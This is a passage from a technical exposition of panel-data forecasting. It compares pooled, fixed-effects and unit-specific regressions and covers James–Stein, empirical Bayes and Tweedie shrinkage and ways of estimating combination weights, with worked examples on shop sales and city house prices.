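### Why the predictor's value matters

With one strictly exogenous predictor, the formula for $h$ becomes

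$$h = \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i^2\, E\left[\frac{(x_{i,T+1}-\bar x_i)^2}{s_i^2}\right],$$

where $\bar x_i$ and $s_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the predictor in the unit's history. A fitted regression line always passes through the point of averages, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point. The tilt does no harm if next period's predictor equals its historical average, and more harm the further away it lies. At the average, $h$ is $\bar\sigma^2$, as if there were no slope to estimate. One standard deviation away it is $2\bar\sigma^2$, and two standard deviations away it is $5\bar\sigma^2$.

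The error that pooling adds also depends on the predictor, because differences in slopes matter most when the predictor is far from its usual value. Pick and Timmermann give the error added by each regression for a single unit, assuming that parameters are unrelated to predictors. The unit's own regression adds $\sigma_i^2\,w_{i,T+1}'Q_i^{-1}w_{i,T+1}/T$ to the noise, and the pooled regression adds $w_{i,T+1}'\Omega w_{i,T+1}$ in a large panel.

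For one predictor, suppose its history is centred on its long-run mean with variance $s^2$, and that intercepts and slopes vary independently across units with variances $\tau_\alpha^2$ and $\tau_\beta^2$. If next period's predictor is a distance $d$ from the mean, the costs are

$$\text{own: } \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{d^2}{s^2}\right), \qquad \text{pooled: } \tau_\alpha^2 + \tau_\beta^2 d^2.$$

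The table uses a noise variance of 4, ten weeks of history, $s^2=1$ and $\tau_\alpha^2=0.625$, with either similar or very different slopes.

| Distance of predictor from its mean | Own regression | Pooled, slope variance 0.1 | Pooled, slope variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.025 | 4.625 |

When slopes are similar, the own regression is better in ordinary weeks, but the pooled one is better once the predictor is more than about 0.87 standard deviations from its mean. When slopes differ a lot, the own regression is better everywhere, and by more in unusual weeks. Near the mean, only the comparison of levels matters. Far from it, the pooled regression is better if the slope variance is below $\sigma^2/(Ts^2)$, the sampling variance of a slope estimated from the unit's own data, which is 0.4 here.

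The more accurate forecast can therefore change from week to week, even for the same shop. The forecaster knows $x_{i,T+1}$ when making the forecast, so can use it to choose between the two. In Pesaran and colleagues' house-price tests, pooling was worse on average when predictors were close to their means and better when they were a standard deviation away, as in the case with similar slopes.

### When parameters are related to predictors

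Larger shops tend to sell more in any week and also to advertise more. Their intercepts are then related to one of the predictors, which is a case of correlated heterogeneity. Pesaran and colleagues measure it by

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N E\big[w_{it}w_{it}'\eta_i\big].$$

A nonzero $\bar q$ moves the pooled coefficients away from the average parameters $\theta$. As the panel grows, they converge to $\theta + \bar Q^{-1}\bar q$, where $\bar Q$ is the average of $E[w_{it}w_{it}']$ over units. This is a bias for an economist who wants to know the effect of advertising, because part of the estimated effect is due to the size of the shops that advertise most.

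The shift is useful for forecasting. Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest average squared error across the panel. If these differ from $\theta$, they must fit better than $\theta$ does, and the improvement is the term $\bar q'\bar Q^{-1}\bar q$ that Proposition 2 subtracts. The proof shows that $\Delta$ cannot be negative because it is the residual variance from a pooled regression of $w_{it}'\eta_i$, the effect of a unit's parameters differing from the average, on the predictors.

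The shops give a simple version. Let all slopes be equal, let the intercepts have variance $\tau^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a shop's intercept and its advertising across the panel. Then

$$\Delta = \tau^2(1-\rho^2).$$

With $\tau^2=0.625$ and a correlation of 0.6, the added error from pooling falls from 0.625 to 0.40, because advertising partly indicates the size of the shop and the pooled regression uses that information.

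This reduction in the error from pooling depends on predictors and parameters being related in the forecast period as they were in the past, which Proposition 2 assumes. If head office tells every small shop to double its advertising, the pooled regression will predict too large a rise in sales, because the small shops have not become large ones. Correlation between predictors and parameters can also increase the first part of $\Delta$, for instance when the units with the most unusual slopes also have the most extreme predictors, so correlated heterogeneity does not always reduce that error.

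### Fixed effects: common slopes, separate levels

A forecaster who expects shops to differ in level but to respond to advertising in much the same way can pool only the slopes. The fixed-effects regression subtracts each unit's averages from its outcomes and predictors, then estimates one set of slopes from all the units together. The forecast is

$$\hat y_{i,T+1}^{FE} = \bar y_i + \hat\beta_{FE}'(x_{i,T+1}-\bar x_i).$$

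This is the unit's own average, adjusted for how far next period's predictors are from their usual values. The forecast error is

$$(\varepsilon_{i,T+1}-\bar\varepsilon_i) - (\hat\beta_{FE}-\beta_i)'(x_{i,T+1}-\bar x_i).$$

The first bracket has variance $\sigma_i^2(1+1/T)$, the same as the error variance of the forecast from the unit's own average in the means-only model. Differences in level do not add to the error, and the second part reflects differences in slopes because the estimation error in $\hat\beta_{FE}$ becomes negligible in a large panel.

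Fixed effects avoid the error that comes from estimating each unit's slope separately from a short history. In the example with similar slopes, the error of the fixed-effects forecast is 0.40 at the mean of the predictor, 0.50 one standard deviation away and 0.80 two away, so it is never worse than either forecast in the table. With very different slopes, the errors are 0.40, 1.40 and 4.40, and a separate regression for each unit is better away from the mean. At the mean, the fixed-effects and separate-regression forecasts both equal $\bar y_i$.

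The remaining weakness is the intercept, which is estimated separately for each unit. A chain of 5,000 shops with five weeks of data estimates the common slope from 25,000 observations but each shop's intercept from only five. Pick and Timmermann say this is why fixed-effects forecasts are imprecise in short panels.

Pooling the levels as well replaces this estimation error with the cost of ignoring differences in level. If slopes are equal, full pooling beats fixed effects when

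$$\tau^2(1-\rho^2) < \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T}.$$

The means-only rule applies here to the part of the level differences that the predictors do not explain. A correlation of 0.6 between intercepts and advertising lengthens the break-even history from 6.4 weeks to 10. Such a correlation therefore makes full pooling more attractive for forecasting, provided that the relation persists. It is still a reason to use fixed effects when estimating the effect of advertising, as econometrics courses usually teach.

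### A pooled regression on the last outcome

A unit's last outcome is always informative about its mean, so a pooled regression on the last outcome takes account of differences in means even though it applies the same intercept and slope to every unit. The size of this effect can be derived by applying Proposition 2 to the means-only model, though Pesaran and colleagues do not state this result.

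Suppose that outcomes really follow $y_{it}=\mu_i+\varepsilon_{it}$, with a common noise variance $\sigma^2$ and random means that have average $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. Within any one unit, last period's outcome is of no use for predicting the next one once the mean is known. Across the panel, though, two outcomes of the same unit share $\mu_i$, so their covariance is $\tau^2$. Each has variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. In a large panel the pooled slope therefore tends to

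$$b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

and the forecast is $m + b\,(y_{iT}-m)$. It shrinks the last observation towards the common mean. Its error beyond next period's noise comes from the part of the unit's deviation that it leaves out and from the part of last period's noise that it lets in:

$$(1-b)^2\tau^2 + b^2\sigma^2 = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Proposition 2 gives the same answer. Ignoring the differences in means would add $\tau^2$ to the mean squared forecast error, but the correlation between those means and the last outcome reduces this increase by $\tau^4/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$.

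With $\tau^2=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the slope is 1/3, so a unit whose last outcome was 1.5 above the common mean gets a forecast 0.5 above that mean. The table compares this forecast with some alternatives at $T=20$.

| Forecast | Error beyond noise |
|---|---|
| Grand mean | 0.50 |
| Pooled regression on the last outcome | 0.33 |
| Pooled regression on the last four outcomes | 0.17 |
| Unit-specific regression on the last outcome | about 0.10 |
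| Unit's own average | 0.05 |

One lag removes a third of the cost of pooling, and four remove two thirds. With $p$ lags the error is $\tau^2\sigma^2/(p\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, because the pooled regression then shrinks the average of the last $p$ outcomes. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/T$ gives the history length at which the unit's own average becomes equally accurate:

$$T = p + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

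The break-even length is two periods for the grand mean, three for the pooled regression with one lag, and six for the pooled regression with four lags. At 20 periods, the unit's own average is far more accurate than any of these pooled forecasts, but the pooled regressions come much closer to it than the grand mean does.

If a pooled autoregression forecasts better than a unit-specific one, the units' means may still differ considerably, because the lags already account for some of the differences. The unit-specific autoregression is also at a disadvantage because it has to estimate a slope whose true value here is zero. A pooled slope of 1/3 is not evidence that shocks persist, since in this model they vanish after one period.

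Removing each unit's average before the regression causes a different error. Every outcome except the last also serves as a predictor, so a high shock raises both the average outcome and the average predictor. In the means-only model, the fixed-effects slope on the previous outcome therefore tends to $-1/T$ instead of zero as the number of units grows. With five periods the slope is −0.2, which would seriously mislead anyone studying how sales evolve. The forecasts are less affected, because the slope error is small and is multiplied by a deviation that is usually modest. At $T=20$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the forecast error beyond noise is 0.052, compared with 0.05 when forecasting with the unit's own average.

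### Differing autoregressive slopes

So far the true slope on the last outcome has been zero in every unit. In many panels, shocks do persist, and for longer in some units than in others. House prices in one city may take years to absorb a shock that another city absorbs in a few months. Each unit then has its own autoregressive slope:

$$y_{it} = \beta_i\,y_{i,t-1}+\varepsilon_{it}, \qquad |\beta_i|<1.$$

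The slope also determines the variance of the unit's outcomes, which is $\sigma_i^2/(1-\beta_i^2)$. With a noise variance of 1, the outcome variance is 1.01 for a slope of 0.1 and 5.26 for a slope of 0.9. The predictor is the last outcome, so it varies more in units with high slopes, and parameters and predictors are therefore related by construction.

Pesaran and Smith (1995), in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*, made this a central issue for panel econometrics. When coefficients differ at random and the model contains no past outcomes, a pooled regression gives an unbiased estimate of the average coefficient. If the predictors include past outcomes, the estimate is biased however large the panel is. Pesaran and colleagues therefore describe heterogeneity in dynamic panels as always correlated, though their appendix gives an exception for when the average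 slope is zero and the slopes are spread symmetrically around it. Few economic series meet these conditions, since most persistent ones have positive slopes.

Suppose half the units in a large panel have a slope of 0.1 and half have a slope of 0.9, all with a noise variance of 1. The average slope is 0.5, but the pooled regression estimates 0.77 because it gives more weight to units with a more variable predictor. Using the average slope would give forecasts an error beyond noise of 0.50. The pooled slope reduces this to 0.27 because it is closer to the true slope of the persistent units, those with a slope of 0.9, where a wrong slope adds the most error. For the units with a slope of 0.1, the pooled forecasts carry far too much of the last shock forward.

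Pesaran and colleagues calculate $\Delta$ for slopes spread evenly over an interval of width 1, again with a noise variance of 1. They find that $\Delta$ is 0.117 when the interval is centred on 0.3 and 0.211 when it is centred on 0.49. The slopes have the same variance in both cases, but the second interval includes slopes close to 1, where outcomes vary widely around their mean and an error in the slope worsens forecasts more. The variance of the slopes alone therefore does not determine how much pooling worsens forecasts in a dynamic panel.

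That variance is also hard to estimate. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, show that in panels with few periods, standard estimators, which assume equal slopes, are biased when the slopes differ. In their simulations, a simple estimator of the average slope performs very well even in samples of moderate size, but estimating the variance of the slopes reliably requires much larger samples and a true variance that is not too close to zero. A forecaster with a short panel may therefore know the average persistence quite well and still be unsure whether the units differ enough to make pooling a mistake.

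## Forecasts that combine pooled and unit-specific information

In a large panel, the noise in a unit's own average is almost unrelated to the bias of the pooled average, so a weighted average of the two forecasts can be more accurate than either. The best weight is hard to find because it depends on how much the units' true means differ, and the forecaster sees only noisy averages.

### The best weight

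Suppose for now that the forecaster knows the common mean $m$ around which the unit means scatter, and their variance $\tau^2$. A shrinkage forecast moves the unit's own average part of the way towards $m$:

$$f_i = m + w\,(\bar y_i - m).$$

With $w=1$ this is the own average, and with $w=0$ it is the common mean. The forecast leaves out a fraction $1-w$ of the unit's true deviation from $m$ and lets in a fraction $w$ of the noise in its average. Its expected squared error beyond next period's noise is therefore

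$$(1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{T}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error that remains:

$$w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2/T}, \qquad \text{remaining error} = \frac{\tau^2\,\sigma_i^2/T}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2/T}.$$

The remaining error equals $w_i$ times the estimation variance of the own average, which is the same as $1-w_i$ times $\tau^2$, so it is smaller than the error of either the pooled or the unit-specific forecast alone. Pick and Timmermann state this equality for the whole MSFE, but it holds only for the part of the MSFE beyond noise.

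When $\tau^2=\sigma_i^2/T$, the pooled and unit-specific forecasts are equally accurate. The best weight is then one half, and the mixture halves the mean squared error beyond irreducible noise. This is where mixing improves most on the better of the two forecasts. The best weight on the unit-specific forecast is close to 1 with very long histories and close to 0 with very similar units, and in both cases the mixture hardly differs from the better forecast.

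The weight need not be exactly right. A mixture of the unit's own average and the common mean beats either one alone as long as the weight on the other is less than twice its best value. Equal weights therefore beat both forecasts whenever the history is between a third and three times the break-even length.

In practice the forecaster must also estimate the common mean, usually by $\bar y$. With fixed unit means and the same weight $w$ for every unit, the average error beyond noise becomes

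$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{NT} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left[(1-w)^2S^2 + w^2\,\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T}\right].$$

The first term is the estimation variance of the pooled average, which no choice of $w$ removes. The best weight has the same form as before, with $S^2$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ in place of $\tau^2$ and $\sigma_i^2$. The table gives results for the five shops, whose means have a variance of 0.625 and whose noise variance is 4. The last column gives results when the forecaster must also estimate the weight, using a method explained below.

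| Weeks of history | Best weight on own average | Own average | Pooled | Mixture, best weight | Mixture, James–Stein weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 5.33 | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 4.80 | 4.66 | 4.44 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 4.40 | 4.58 | 4.28 | 4.35 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 4.20 | 4.54 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The best mixture has a lower average MSFE than both the pooled and unit-specific forecasts at every length, with 4.44 at five weeks and 4.28 at ten. At the break-even length of 6.4 weeks, it removes 40 percent of the error beyond noise. It would remove half if the common mean were known exactly, but five shops give only a rough estimate of it.

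Shared shocks change the weight in the same way they changed the pooling rule. If the noise in any two shops has correlation $\rho$, then $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/T$ replaces $\sigma^2/T$. With a correlation of 0.5 and five weeks of data, the best weight on a shop's own average rises from 0.44 to 0.61.

### The James–Stein theorem

A forecaster who doesn't know $S^2$ can still estimate the weight from how widely the observed averages spread. Before 1956, statisticians firmly conjectured that no method of estimating several unrelated means beats the separate averages for every possible set of true means. Charles Stein disproved this. According to *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012), his proof assumes independent normal observations, one for each unknown mean, with the same known variance, and measures loss as the sum of squared errors.

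In 1961, Willard James and Stein gave an explicit formula. Write $v=\sigma^2/T$ for the variance of each unit's average. The version that shrinks towards the pooled average is

$$f_i = \bar y + \left(1-\frac{(N-3)\,v}{\sum_j(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2}\right)(\bar y_i-\bar y).$$

With four or more units, the James–Stein forecast that shrinks towards the pooled average has a lower total expected squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true means are. If the forecaster shrinks towards a number chosen beforehand, three units are enough, and $N-2$ replaces $N-3$ in the shrinkage factor. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) covers both targets and describes the pooled average as a particularly natural target.

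The formula estimates the best weight on the pooled average, $v/(S^2+v)$. Noise spreads the observed averages further apart than the true means, so their variance is $S^2+v$ on average. Dividing $v$ by the observed variance would put $N-1$ in the numerator. The formula uses $N-3$ instead because the reciprocal of a noisy quantity tends to be too large.

The theorem doesn't require the units to be related. *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) calls this surprising, since independence gives no statistical reason to connect the separate means. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) explains that the improvement remains even when the true means lie arbitrarily far from the target, but it becomes very small because widely spread averages push the weight on each unit's own average towards 1. A forecaster who combines shop sales with house price growth,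 after scaling both to equal noise, should expect no total loss and almost no gain.

The James–Stein forecast's guarantee holds relative to the own averages but not relative to pooling. With three weeks of data from the shops, for example, its average MSFE is 4.99, compared with 4.77 for plain pooling. The guarantee also applies only to the total over units, so the forecast for a unit with an unusual mean can be worse than that unit's own average. With few units, much of the potential gain is lost in estimating the weight. If the means of the $N$ units are drawn from a normal distribution, the forecast achieves a fraction $(N-3)/(N-1)$ of the gain over own averages that the best weight would give. This fraction is half with five units and 99 percent with 300.

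The formula can give a unit's own average a negative weight when the observed averages lie close together. Setting such weights to zero improves the forecast, lowering the MSFE from 4.64 to 4.60 for the shops at five weeks.

### Best linear unbiased prediction and empirical Bayes

Econometricians reached the same weight from another direction. In 1962 Arthur Goldberger derived the best linear unbiased predictor, which has the lowest expected squared error among forecasts that are linear in past outcomes and unbiased on average over the random unit means. In a panel regression with common slopes and random intercepts, as Pick and Timmermann present it, the forecast is

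$$\hat y_{i,T+1} = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta' x_{i,T+1} + \frac{\tau^2}{T\tau^2+\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^T \hat u_{it},$$

where $\hat u_{it}$ is the gap between the unit's outcome and what the common regression predicts for it. The sum is $T$ times the unit's average gap, so the weight on that average is $T\tau^2/(T\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is $w_i$ again. Without predictors, the formula reduces to the shrinkage forecast.

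When the model includes predictors, the combined forecast keeps the common slope but shrinks each unit's intercept towards the average one. It lies between full pooling, which uses the common prediction alone, and fixed effects, which add the unit's whole average gap from that prediction. The shrinkage makes the forecast less noisy than fixed effects in short panels.

Goldberger's argument does not assume normal distributions, but it applies only to linear forecasts. If the noise and the unit means are both normal, the same mixture is also the Bayesian posterior mean, the expected value of $\mu_i$ given the unit's history, and no forecast, linear or not, has a lower expected squared error. A fully Bayesian analyst would start with a prior distribution for the unit means, while an empirical Bayes analyst estimates that distribution from the panel, using the other units as evidence about what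 mean a new unit is likely to have.

Statisticians developed the empirical Bayes interpretation of the James-Stein estimator after James and Stein had derived it another way. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews the estimator in those terms. The interpretation is helpful because it extends easily to units with unequal noise, with each unit getting its own weight.

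We can apply this to the city from the beginning, which averages 6 percent in a panel that averages 3. If the 300 five-year averages have a variance of 2.8 and the noise variance is 9, noise accounts for $9/5=1.8$ of the 2.8, which leaves about 1.0 for $\tau^2$. The weight on the city's own average is $1/2.8=0.36$, and the forecast is $3+0.36\times3$, or about 4.1 percent. A city with the same average but twice the noise variance would get a weight of 0.22 and a forecast of about 3.7 percent.

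### Combination weights when there are predictors

With predictors, the forecaster can combine either the forecasts or the estimated parameters. Pesaran and colleagues combine forecasts, and their main scheme uses one weight $\omega$ on the unit-specific forecast for all units. In a large panel, the weight that minimizes the average MSFE is

$$\omega^* = \frac{\Delta-\psi/T}{\Delta+h/T-2\psi/T}.$$

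As in the comparison of the two extremes, $\Delta$ is the forecast error added by ignoring differences between units, and $h/T$ is the error added by estimating each unit's parameters. The term $\psi/T$ is the covariance between the two forecasts' errors, excluding the contribution of noise. It is zero when predictors are strictly exogenous, and the weight is then $\Delta/(\Delta+h/T)$. When the only predictor is a constant, this weight equals $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\bar\sigma^2/T)$. In every case, $\omega^*$ is below one half exactly when pooled forecasts are more accurate than unit-specific ones.

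When the predictors include past outcomes, $\psi$ can differ from zero because unit-specific regressions on short histories are biased. Pesaran and colleagues estimate that bias by splitting each history in half. A regression on half the data has about twice the bias, so subtracting the full-sample estimate from the average of the two half-sample estimates gives roughly the full-sample bias. They derive a similar weight for combining unit-specific forecasts with fixed-effects forecasts. Both forecasts use the unit's own level, so the error in the level cancels and the weight depends on the slopes.

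They also give a weight for each unit, for the case where parameters are unrelated to predictors and the predictors are strictly exogenous:

$$\omega_i^* = \frac{w_{i,T+1}'\,\Omega\, w_{i,T+1}}{w_{i,T+1}'\left(\sigma_i^2Q_i^{-1}/T+\Omega\right)w_{i,T+1}}.$$

This weight changes with next period's predictors. If a unit's predictor is about to take an extreme value, the right mix of pooled and unit-specific forecasts may be quite different from last period's.

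Empirical Bayes combines parameters. It applies a matrix of weights to the unit's own estimates and gives the rest of the weight to the average of all units' estimates:

$$\hat\theta_{i}^{EB} = W_i\hat\theta_i + (I-W_i)\bar\theta, \qquad W_i = \left(I+\tfrac{1}{T}\sigma_i^2Q_i^{-1}\Omega^{-1}\right)^{-1}.$$

It can therefore keep most of a unit's own level while replacing most of its slope. The weights don't depend on next period's predictors, and they equal the unit-specific combination weights only when the forecaster estimates a single parameter per unit.

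The next table adds both methods to the earlier example of shops with one predictor, similar slopes and ten weeks of history. It shows errors beyond noise, assuming the forecaster knows the variances of the noise, intercepts and slopes.

| Distance of predictor from its mean | Own regression | Pooled | Weight on own forecast | Combined forecast | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
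| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Empirical Bayes gives the shop's own intercept a weight of 0.61 and its own slope a weight of 0.20 in every week. The combined forecast applies one weight to both, so in unusual weeks it must greatly reduce the weight on the shop's intercept in order to reduce the weight on its poorly estimated slope. If the slope variance were 1 instead of 0.1, the intercept and slope would need similar weights and the two methods would be almost equally accurate.

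These advantages assume that the forecaster's model is right. The formulas for empirical Bayes and the unit-specific weights rule out correlated heterogeneity and predictors that depend on past noise, but the common weight allows for both. Empirical Bayes also shrinks towards the average slope, while a combination moves the forecast towards the pooled forecast. In the earlier example with autoregressive slopes of 0.1 and 0.9, the pooled slope forecasts better across the panel than the average slope.

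### Shrinkage without a normal distribution of means

If the units are equally noisy, linear shrinkage moves them all towards the centre by the same proportion. This works poorly when the unit means form clusters. Suppose half of the 300 cities have a mean of 1 percent and half have a mean of 5 percent, and each city's five-year average has a noise variance of 1.8. A city with an average of 4 percent very likely belongs to the upper cluster, so its forecast should be higher than 4 percent. Linear shrinkage instead lowers it to 3.7 percent, towards the overall mean of 3 percent, although no city has that mean.

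Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2018), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, avoid choosing a shape for the distribution of means. They use Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, though the astronomer Arthur Eddington had derived it earlier. Let $p(\bar y)$ be the density of the observed unit averages across the panel. It is the unknown density of means $\pi(\mu)$ blurred by normal noise with variance $v$:

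$$p(\bar y)=\int \phi_v(\bar y-\mu)\,\pi(\mu)\,d\mu.$$

Differentiating the normal density $\phi_v$ brings down a factor $(\mu-\bar y)/v$, so

$$p'(\bar y)=\frac{1}{v}\int(\mu-\bar y)\,\phi_v(\bar y-\mu)\,\pi(\mu)\,d\mu = \frac{p(\bar y)}{v}\Big(E[\mu\mid\bar y]-\bar y\Big).$$

Rearranging gives the formula:

$$E[\mu_i\mid\bar y_i] = \bar y_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,\frac{d}{d\bar y_i}\ln p(\bar y_i).$$

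The formula does not contain the unknown distribution $\pi$, so the forecaster needs only the density of the averages, which can be estimated directly from the panel. If that density rises to the right of a unit's average, more units have averages just above it than just below, and the unit's average is more likely to be too low than too high. The correction then raises the forecast, to 4.6 percent for the city with an average of 4 percent. If the unit means are normally distributed, $\ln p$ is a parabola and the formula reduces to linear shrinkage.

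Liu and colleagues apply this to a panel where each outcome also depends on the previous period's outcome, with the same slope for all units. They estimate the slope first, remove its effect, and then use the joint density of what remains and each unit's starting value. Including the starting value allows for units that began high because their long-run level is high. They note that earlier forecasts based on the best linear unbiased predictor assumed no relation between a unit's starting value and its long-run level.

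Their theorem compares the forecast with that of an oracle, a hypothetical forecaster who knows the common parameters and the distribution of unit levels but not any individual unit's level. As the number of units grows with $T$ fixed, the forecast's extra error becomes negligible relative to the oracle's uncertainty about the levels, even when all units are identical. The theorem assumes normal noise with the same variance across units and periods.

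The drawback is that the forecaster has to estimate the slope of a log density, which is hard in the tails, where the few most unusual units lie. Liu and colleagues accept that in a finite panel one of the two simple extremes may do quite well because it needs no density estimate. But they found that their forecast matched or beat both extremes in simulations and on bank revenues.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

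The variance of the estimated means, or of the estimated coefficients, includes estimation error as well as the variance of the true values. A common mistake is to use it as the variance of the true values alone. In the panel of 300 cities, this would mean using 2.8 for $\tau^2$ instead of 1.0, which would raise the weight on a city's own average from 0.36 to 0.61 and the error beyond noise from 0.64 to 0.82. Pick and Timmermann describe a correction that subtracts the average estimation variance. The result can be negative in small samples, so forecasters restrict the weights to between 0 and 1. The empirical Bayes forecast of Pesaran and colleagues uses the uncorrected variance, so it shrinks less than it should when histories are short.

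A fully Bayesian approach also puts prior distributions on the variances to account for uncertainty about the weights. Pick and Timmermann report that the results of an early study of short dynamic panels generally favored this approach over empirical Bayes. Pesaran and colleagues found in simulations that its forecasts depend heavily on the choice of prior. It is also slow. For 500 units and 20 periods, Pick and Timmermann's simulation-based version took over 1,000 times as long as separate regressions, compared with about 3.5 times for the combination.

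Unequal noise causes a different problem, because the usual empirical Bayes estimate of $\tau^2$ assumes that a unit's mean is unrelated to its noise variance. Kwon (2023), in *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models*, gives the example of teachers, whose estimated effects on test scores are less noisy when they have taught more pupils. If better teachers get larger classes, the assumption fails. If the noisy units also have unusual means, a $\tau^2$ estimated from all units is too small for them and pulls them too far towards the centre. Kwon points out that when variances are unequal, empirical Bayes is not guaranteed to beat even the unshrunk averages.

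Kwon instead chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimizing an estimate of the forecast error itself. Let $v_i=\sigma_i^2/T$, and let $b_i=v_i/(\lambda+v_i)$ be the weight on the centre $m$, where $\lambda$ takes the place of $\tau^2$. For a single unit, the estimate is

$$b_i^2(\bar y_i-m)^2 + (1-2b_i)\,v_i.$$

Since $(\bar y_i-m)^2$ has expected value $(\mu_i-m)^2+v_i$, the whole expression has expected value $b_i^2(\mu_i-m)^2+(1-b_i)^2v_i$, which is the true expected error of the mixture at those weights. The forecaster adds these estimates over all units and picks the $\lambda$ and $m$ with the lowest total. Kwon proves that, as the number of units grows, the resulting error approaches the lowest that any forecast of this form could achieve. The result holds without normal noise, normal means or independence between means and variances, though the proof assumes the noise variances are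 known.

Kwon also lets the unit means drift over time. To forecast the next period, the method finds the weights that would have best predicted period $T$ from the periods before it, then applies those weights with the window moved forward one period. This works only if the next period relates to the past as period $T$ did. In data on 1,185 New York City teachers over six years, the forecasts had a 35 percent lower mean squared error than the conventional estimates, which assume that a teacher's effect never changes. Much of that gain may come from allowing for drift, not from how the weights are chosen.

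Davis and Hector (2026), in *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models*, object that an unbiased estimate of the error need not lead to an unbiased choice of weight. With equal noise and a common weight, the estimate is lowest when the weight on the pooled average is

$$\hat b = \frac{(N-1)\,v}{\sum_j(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2}.$$

The denominator of $\hat b$ is random, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a reciprocal exceeds the reciprocal of the average. So $\hat b$ is on average larger than the best weight $v/(S^2+v)$, and the forecaster borrows too much from other units. The $N-3$ in the James–Stein formula corrects this bias. If the unit means are normal draws, $\hat b$ is on average $(N-1)/(N-3)$ times the best weight. With 300 units it is less than 1 percent too large on average, but with five units it is twice as large as it should be.

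For the five shops, $\hat b$ is always twice the James–Stein weight. *Stein Estimation for Spherically Symmetric Distributions* (2012) gives the range of constants for which this kind of shrinkage improves on the separate averages, and twice the James–Stein constant is the upper end of that range. Without a cap, minimizing the estimated error would therefore give forecasts no more accurate than the shops' own averages. With $\hat b$ capped at 1, the MSFE at five weeks is 4.56, lower than with the James–Stein weight, because borrowing heavily does little harm at that length. At twenty weeks, borrowing too much does more harm because the units differ more clearly. The MSFE is then 4.20, and almost all of the gain over own averages is gone.

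The remedy of Davis and Hector uses a second estimate of the error, which treats the observed differences between units as if they were the true ones. This exaggerates the bias from pooling, so minimizing it leads to less borrowing. They use the gap between the two minimizing weights to estimate how far the original choice overshoots. For a given centre, the corrected weight on the pooled average is

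$$\tilde b = \frac{(N-1)\,v}{\sum_j(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2+(N-1)\,v}.$$

In their simulations with three groups and four coefficients each, the original criterion, an unbiased risk estimate, led to a higher error than the groups' own estimates in 9.28 percent of runs. The corrected criterion did so in 2.15 percent. The correction mainly reduced this risk and hardly changed the typical gain. The median error was 93 percent of that of the groups' own estimates with the original criterion and 92 percent with the corrected one.

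It can also borrow too little. In a large panel where fully pooled and unit-specific forecasts are equally accurate, $\tilde b$ is about one third when one half would be best, which raises the error beyond irreducible noise by about 11 percent. When Davis and Hector simulated 15 identical groups, the weights on the common centre clustered around 0.5, though full pooling would have been best. A forecaster with hundreds of units and one common weight therefore has little reason to use the correction. But Davis and Hector estimate a separate weight for each group, so adding groups also adds weights to estimate and doesn't solve the problem.

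### Pooling within groups of similar units

When a forecaster pools only units known to be alike, the best weight depends on the variance of the means within that group instead of the variance across all units, as does the pooling rule. Suppose the shops with means of 9 and 9.5 are in suburbs and the other three are in town centres. The variance of the means is 0.125 for the suburban shops and 0.25 for the town-centre shops, compared with 0.625 overall. The break-even length is therefore 32 weeks for the suburban shops and 16 weeks for the town-centre shops, instead of 6.4 weeks when all five are pooled.

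With ten weeks of data, pooling within these groups gives an average MSFE of 4.29. Pooling all five shops gives 4.58, and the best mixture of the overall average and each shop's own average gives 4.28. So knowing the groups reduces the error here about as much as knowing the best weight. Shrinking each shop's own average towards its group average, again with the best weights, lowers the MSFE to 4.24. However, smaller groups have noisier averages, and a group of one uses only the unit's own history.

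Usually nobody hands the forecaster the right groups. Several methods sort units into clusters with common parameters, so that if shop A's forecast uses shop B's data, the reverse is also true. Nibbering and Paap (2019), in *Panel Forecasting with Asymmetric Grouping*, drop this symmetry. One reason is unequal noise, which can make pooling good for one unit and bad for the other. Position matters as well. If unit $i$'s forecast averages the histories of a set $s$ of units, all of length $T$, their formula for the error beyond noise becomes, in the means-only model,

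$$\left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{l\in s}\mu_l-\mu_i\right)^2+\frac{1}{|s|^2\,T}\sum_{l\in s}\sigma_l^2.$$

The biases in the first term can cancel. The forecast for the shop with a mean of 10 is most accurate when it uses all five histories, since those of the shops with means of 9 and 11 bias it in opposite directions. With ten weeks of data, the forecast for the shop with a mean of 9 is most accurate when it uses only that shop's history and that of the shop with a mean of 9.5.

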